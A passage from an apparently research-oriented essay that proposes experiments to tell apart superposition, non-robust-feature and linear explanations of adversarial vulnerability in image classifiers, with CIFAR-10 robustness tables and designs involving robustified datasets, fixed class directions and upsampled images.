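A network can therefore learn the correct rule from interference, but only if it shares the interference pattern. Nothing in these data would make a network trained from scratch reproduce that pattern. The 99 properties are unrelated to the label, so swapping cats and dogs would leave the data looking the same, and a given property is as likely to push the new network's readout towards "cat" as towards "dog".

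One arrangement could be more likely only if that property were linked to the label. The property would then help to predict the label, so the perturbation would contain a useful feature. In this simple setting, interference with no predictive value therefore cannot explain why freshly trained networks succeed with fixed targets.

The experiment would test whether this also holds for nonlinear networks and correlated properties. If fresh networks learned the correct rule from properties unrelated to the label, training on relabelled data would be much weaker evidence for non-robust features. If researchers then linked the properties to the label, and networks without superposition learned as well as networks with it, the predictive patterns would explain the result without interference. The linear explanation makes no specific prediction here because every network in the table has a linear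 readout.

Researchers also need to control for an explanation that involves neither kind of feature. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) treats natural images as a thin surface in the space of all possible images. In its example, which has the classes "cat" and "guacamole", the decision boundary lies close to this surface, dipping just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. An attack pushes a cat image down through the boundary, to twice the boundary's distance from the surface. If a new network learns to classify the pushed image as guacamole and places its own boundary just above it, the clean cat image lies on the other side of that boundary and is classified correctly.

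The same reasoning should apply to any direction in which clean images don't vary. Researchers could test this without attacking any network by adding a few input dimensions that are zero in all clean data, then raising them for examples with one new label and lowering them for examples with the other. If a new network trained on these examples classified clean data correctly, that wouldn't be evidence of either interference or predictive features.

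So far, only the ordinary version of relabelled training seems to have been tried. Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10, but they used complete attacks without separating evidence from interference.

### Interference after training on the robustified dataset

Standard training on the robustified dataset uses no adversarial examples, so if the resulting networks are more robust than ordinary ones, the cause must be the images. Researchers could then check whether these networks also have less interference between features.

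Crawford and colleagues measured the robustness of such networks on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD attacks aimed at chosen classes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Robustified set, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
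| Original images, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The comparison should use small perturbations, because training on robustified images gives almost no protection at 8/255. The control set is a better baseline than the original images, because networks trained on it have similar clean accuracy to those trained on robustified images. The comparison should also use an attack stronger than PGD, such as AutoAttack, because PGD has previously overestimated the robustness of networks trained on robustified images.

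If interference causes most of the vulnerability, networks trained on robustified images should have clearly less interference than those trained on the control set. If they have just as much, their gain in robustness would need another explanation, and the non-robust-feature account already offers one. Finding less interference would be harder to interpret, because removing brittle patterns leaves fewer features to represent, so both accounts allow interference to fall.

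Varying the width of the networks could help tell the superposition and non-robust-feature explanations apart. Under the superposition explanation, wider networks trained on the same robustified images should be more robust, while the non-robust-feature explanation gives no strong reason to expect this. It would count against the linear explanation if networks trained on the two sets had equally steep gradients but very different robustness to small attacks.

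No one seems to have measured interference in these networks. To check their conclusion that non-robust features had returned, Crawford and colleagues used a network trained on robustified images to make another dataset in the same way. The new images looked more like the control set than like robustified images. A supporter of superposition could reply that the network had learned robust features and mixed them together, so measuring interference would be valuable.

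For now, researchers can only estimate superposition in real networks indirectly. They can calculate the overlap between class directions from the weights, but only for the last layer. For earlier layers they rely on sparse autoencoders, whose results depend on their settings. When Bereska and colleagues used a weak sparsity penalty, the feature count kept growing as the autoencoder got larger, but it levelled off with a suitable penalty. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings, and advise against taking the count literally.

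A network trained on robustified images may respond unusually to ordinary photographs, so researchers should measure each network on both. They should also test their measures on toy networks with known interference, such as pairs with the same interference but different numbers of important directions in their activations. If an autoencoder reconstructed the activations of one network in each pair better than the other's, its error would depend on something besides interference. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has yet tested Gorton and Lewis's reconstruction measure for such confounds.

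### Changing interference in a trained classifier

The most direct test would be to change the interference in an image classifier and measure whether its robustness changes as a result. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, and Bereska and colleagues list it as future work. This test is easiest in the last layer, where researchers can choose the class directions.

For ten classes in five dimensions, they could fix the class directions in one of two ways and train the rest of the network around them:

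| Arrangement | Overlaps between classes | Mean absolute overlap | Distance to the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pairs | −1 with one other class, 0 with the rest | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Equal overlaps | ⅓ with three other classes, −⅓ with six | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The distances are for an activation vector of length 1 that points exactly along its class direction. Both arrangements have the same number of classes and dimensions, the same sum of squared weights and the same rank. Ordinary training produces an overlap between those of the two arrangements. In the CIFAR-10 transformers with a five-dimensional layer, the class directions had a mean absolute overlap of 0.23.

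If interference between classes matters, equal overlaps should make the network easier to fool. The nearest boundary is 18% closer to the activation vector, so the perturbation needed to fool it should be about 18% smaller if pixel changes move the activations equally easily in both networks. Researchers would need several random seeds to detect such a modest effect.

The networks should also have the same clean accuracy and total weight size. Whether they should have the same gradient size is a harder question. Two networks with equally large gradients are almost equally vulnerable to small attacks. In the toy networks, interference does its damage by making gradients larger. If researchers hold the gradients fixed, they also hold back the effect they want to measure. They should therefore run the experiment both ways:

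- **Accuracy and weight size matched:** a change in robustness would show that interference matters. No change would count against interference between classes as an important cause.
- **Gradient size matched as well:** a remaining change would show that interference does something the linear explanation leaves out. If the change disappeared, interference would work entirely through the gradients, and the two explanations would describe the same process at different levels.

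Because the images are the same throughout, a large change in robustness would also show that brittle patterns in the data don't determine vulnerability by themselves. This would contradict a strong version of Ilyas and colleagues' account, though they never claimed that the patterns alone determine vulnerability.

The narrow-layer experiment by Stevinson and colleagues comes closest to this design, but clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 transformers rose sharply as the layer widened. Their ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-100 would be better suited, because clean accuracy hardly changed with width while the mean absolute overlap fell from 0.16 to 0.05. They report overlaps and attack profiles for those networks, but not the robust accuracy needed for even this simple comparison.

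Earlier layers are harder to control. Bereska and colleagues suggest that softmax linear units, an alternative to the usual activation functions, could limit superposition. They found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut their feature count by up to half in small networks. But dropout also lowered accuracy, and it probably makes networks store features redundantly. No method yet seems to change only interference in the middle of a network.

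### Larger images with no new information

Replacing every pixel of a 32 by 32 image with an 8 by 8 block of identical pixels gives the image 64 times as many coordinates without adding information. The max-norm budget can stay fixed, but the L2 budget has to grow with the square root of the number of coordinates, here from 0.5 to 4, to keep the typical change per pixel the same.

Researchers should keep the number and width of the later layers fixed and compare networks at the same stage of training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

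The most important control is the starting weights. If the first layer connects every unit to every pixel, researchers could start from a network for small images, copy each first-layer weight to all 64 pixels in its block and divide it by 64. The enlarged network would give the same answers as the small one, and a max-norm attack would have the same effect on both. Ordinary random weights shrink only by a factor of 8 when the number of inputs grows 64-fold, so the attack's effect on a first-layer unit would start out 8 times as large.

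Training would not remove this difference. Gradient descent changes a first-layer unit's weights by adding multiples of the training images. All 64 copies of a pixel are equal in these images, so every weight in a block changes by the same amount, and the random differences between those weights remain. An attacker can exploit these differences by changing the copies in different directions. This argument is less exact for convolutional networks, where each unit receives input from only a small patch.

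If high dimension makes networks vulnerable because randomness from initialization remains in their weights, vulnerability should grow with image size when the initial weights are random but not when they are copied. Weight decay should slow this growth, because it shrinks the random differences between weights. Averaging each block of pixels in an attacked image should also restore many correct answers.

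Differences between copies are zero in every clean image, so they can't predict the class. If attacks relied on these differences, the non-robust-feature explanation could not account for the added vulnerability. If vulnerability did not grow even after ordinary initialization, this would count against the claim that extra dimensions alone increase vulnerability. The superposition explanation predicts no growth as long as the later layers represent the same features, so it could not explain any growth that did appear unless interference had also increased.

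Parts of this experiment have already been done. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, vulnerability grew with image size, and stronger regularisation reduced the effect. That fits the idea of leftover random weights, but they did not use a copied start to separate this cause from others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe an earlier test with copied MNIST pixels as inconclusive because the images were so simple.

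Their own experiment shrank large photographs instead, so the larger versions contained more detail. A classifier built on CLIP resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. On the pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version still fell tenfold between the smallest and largest sizes. The network's input had the same number of dimensions each time, so the fall must have another cause, such as the extra detail in the larger pictures or the larger number of pixels the attacker could change.
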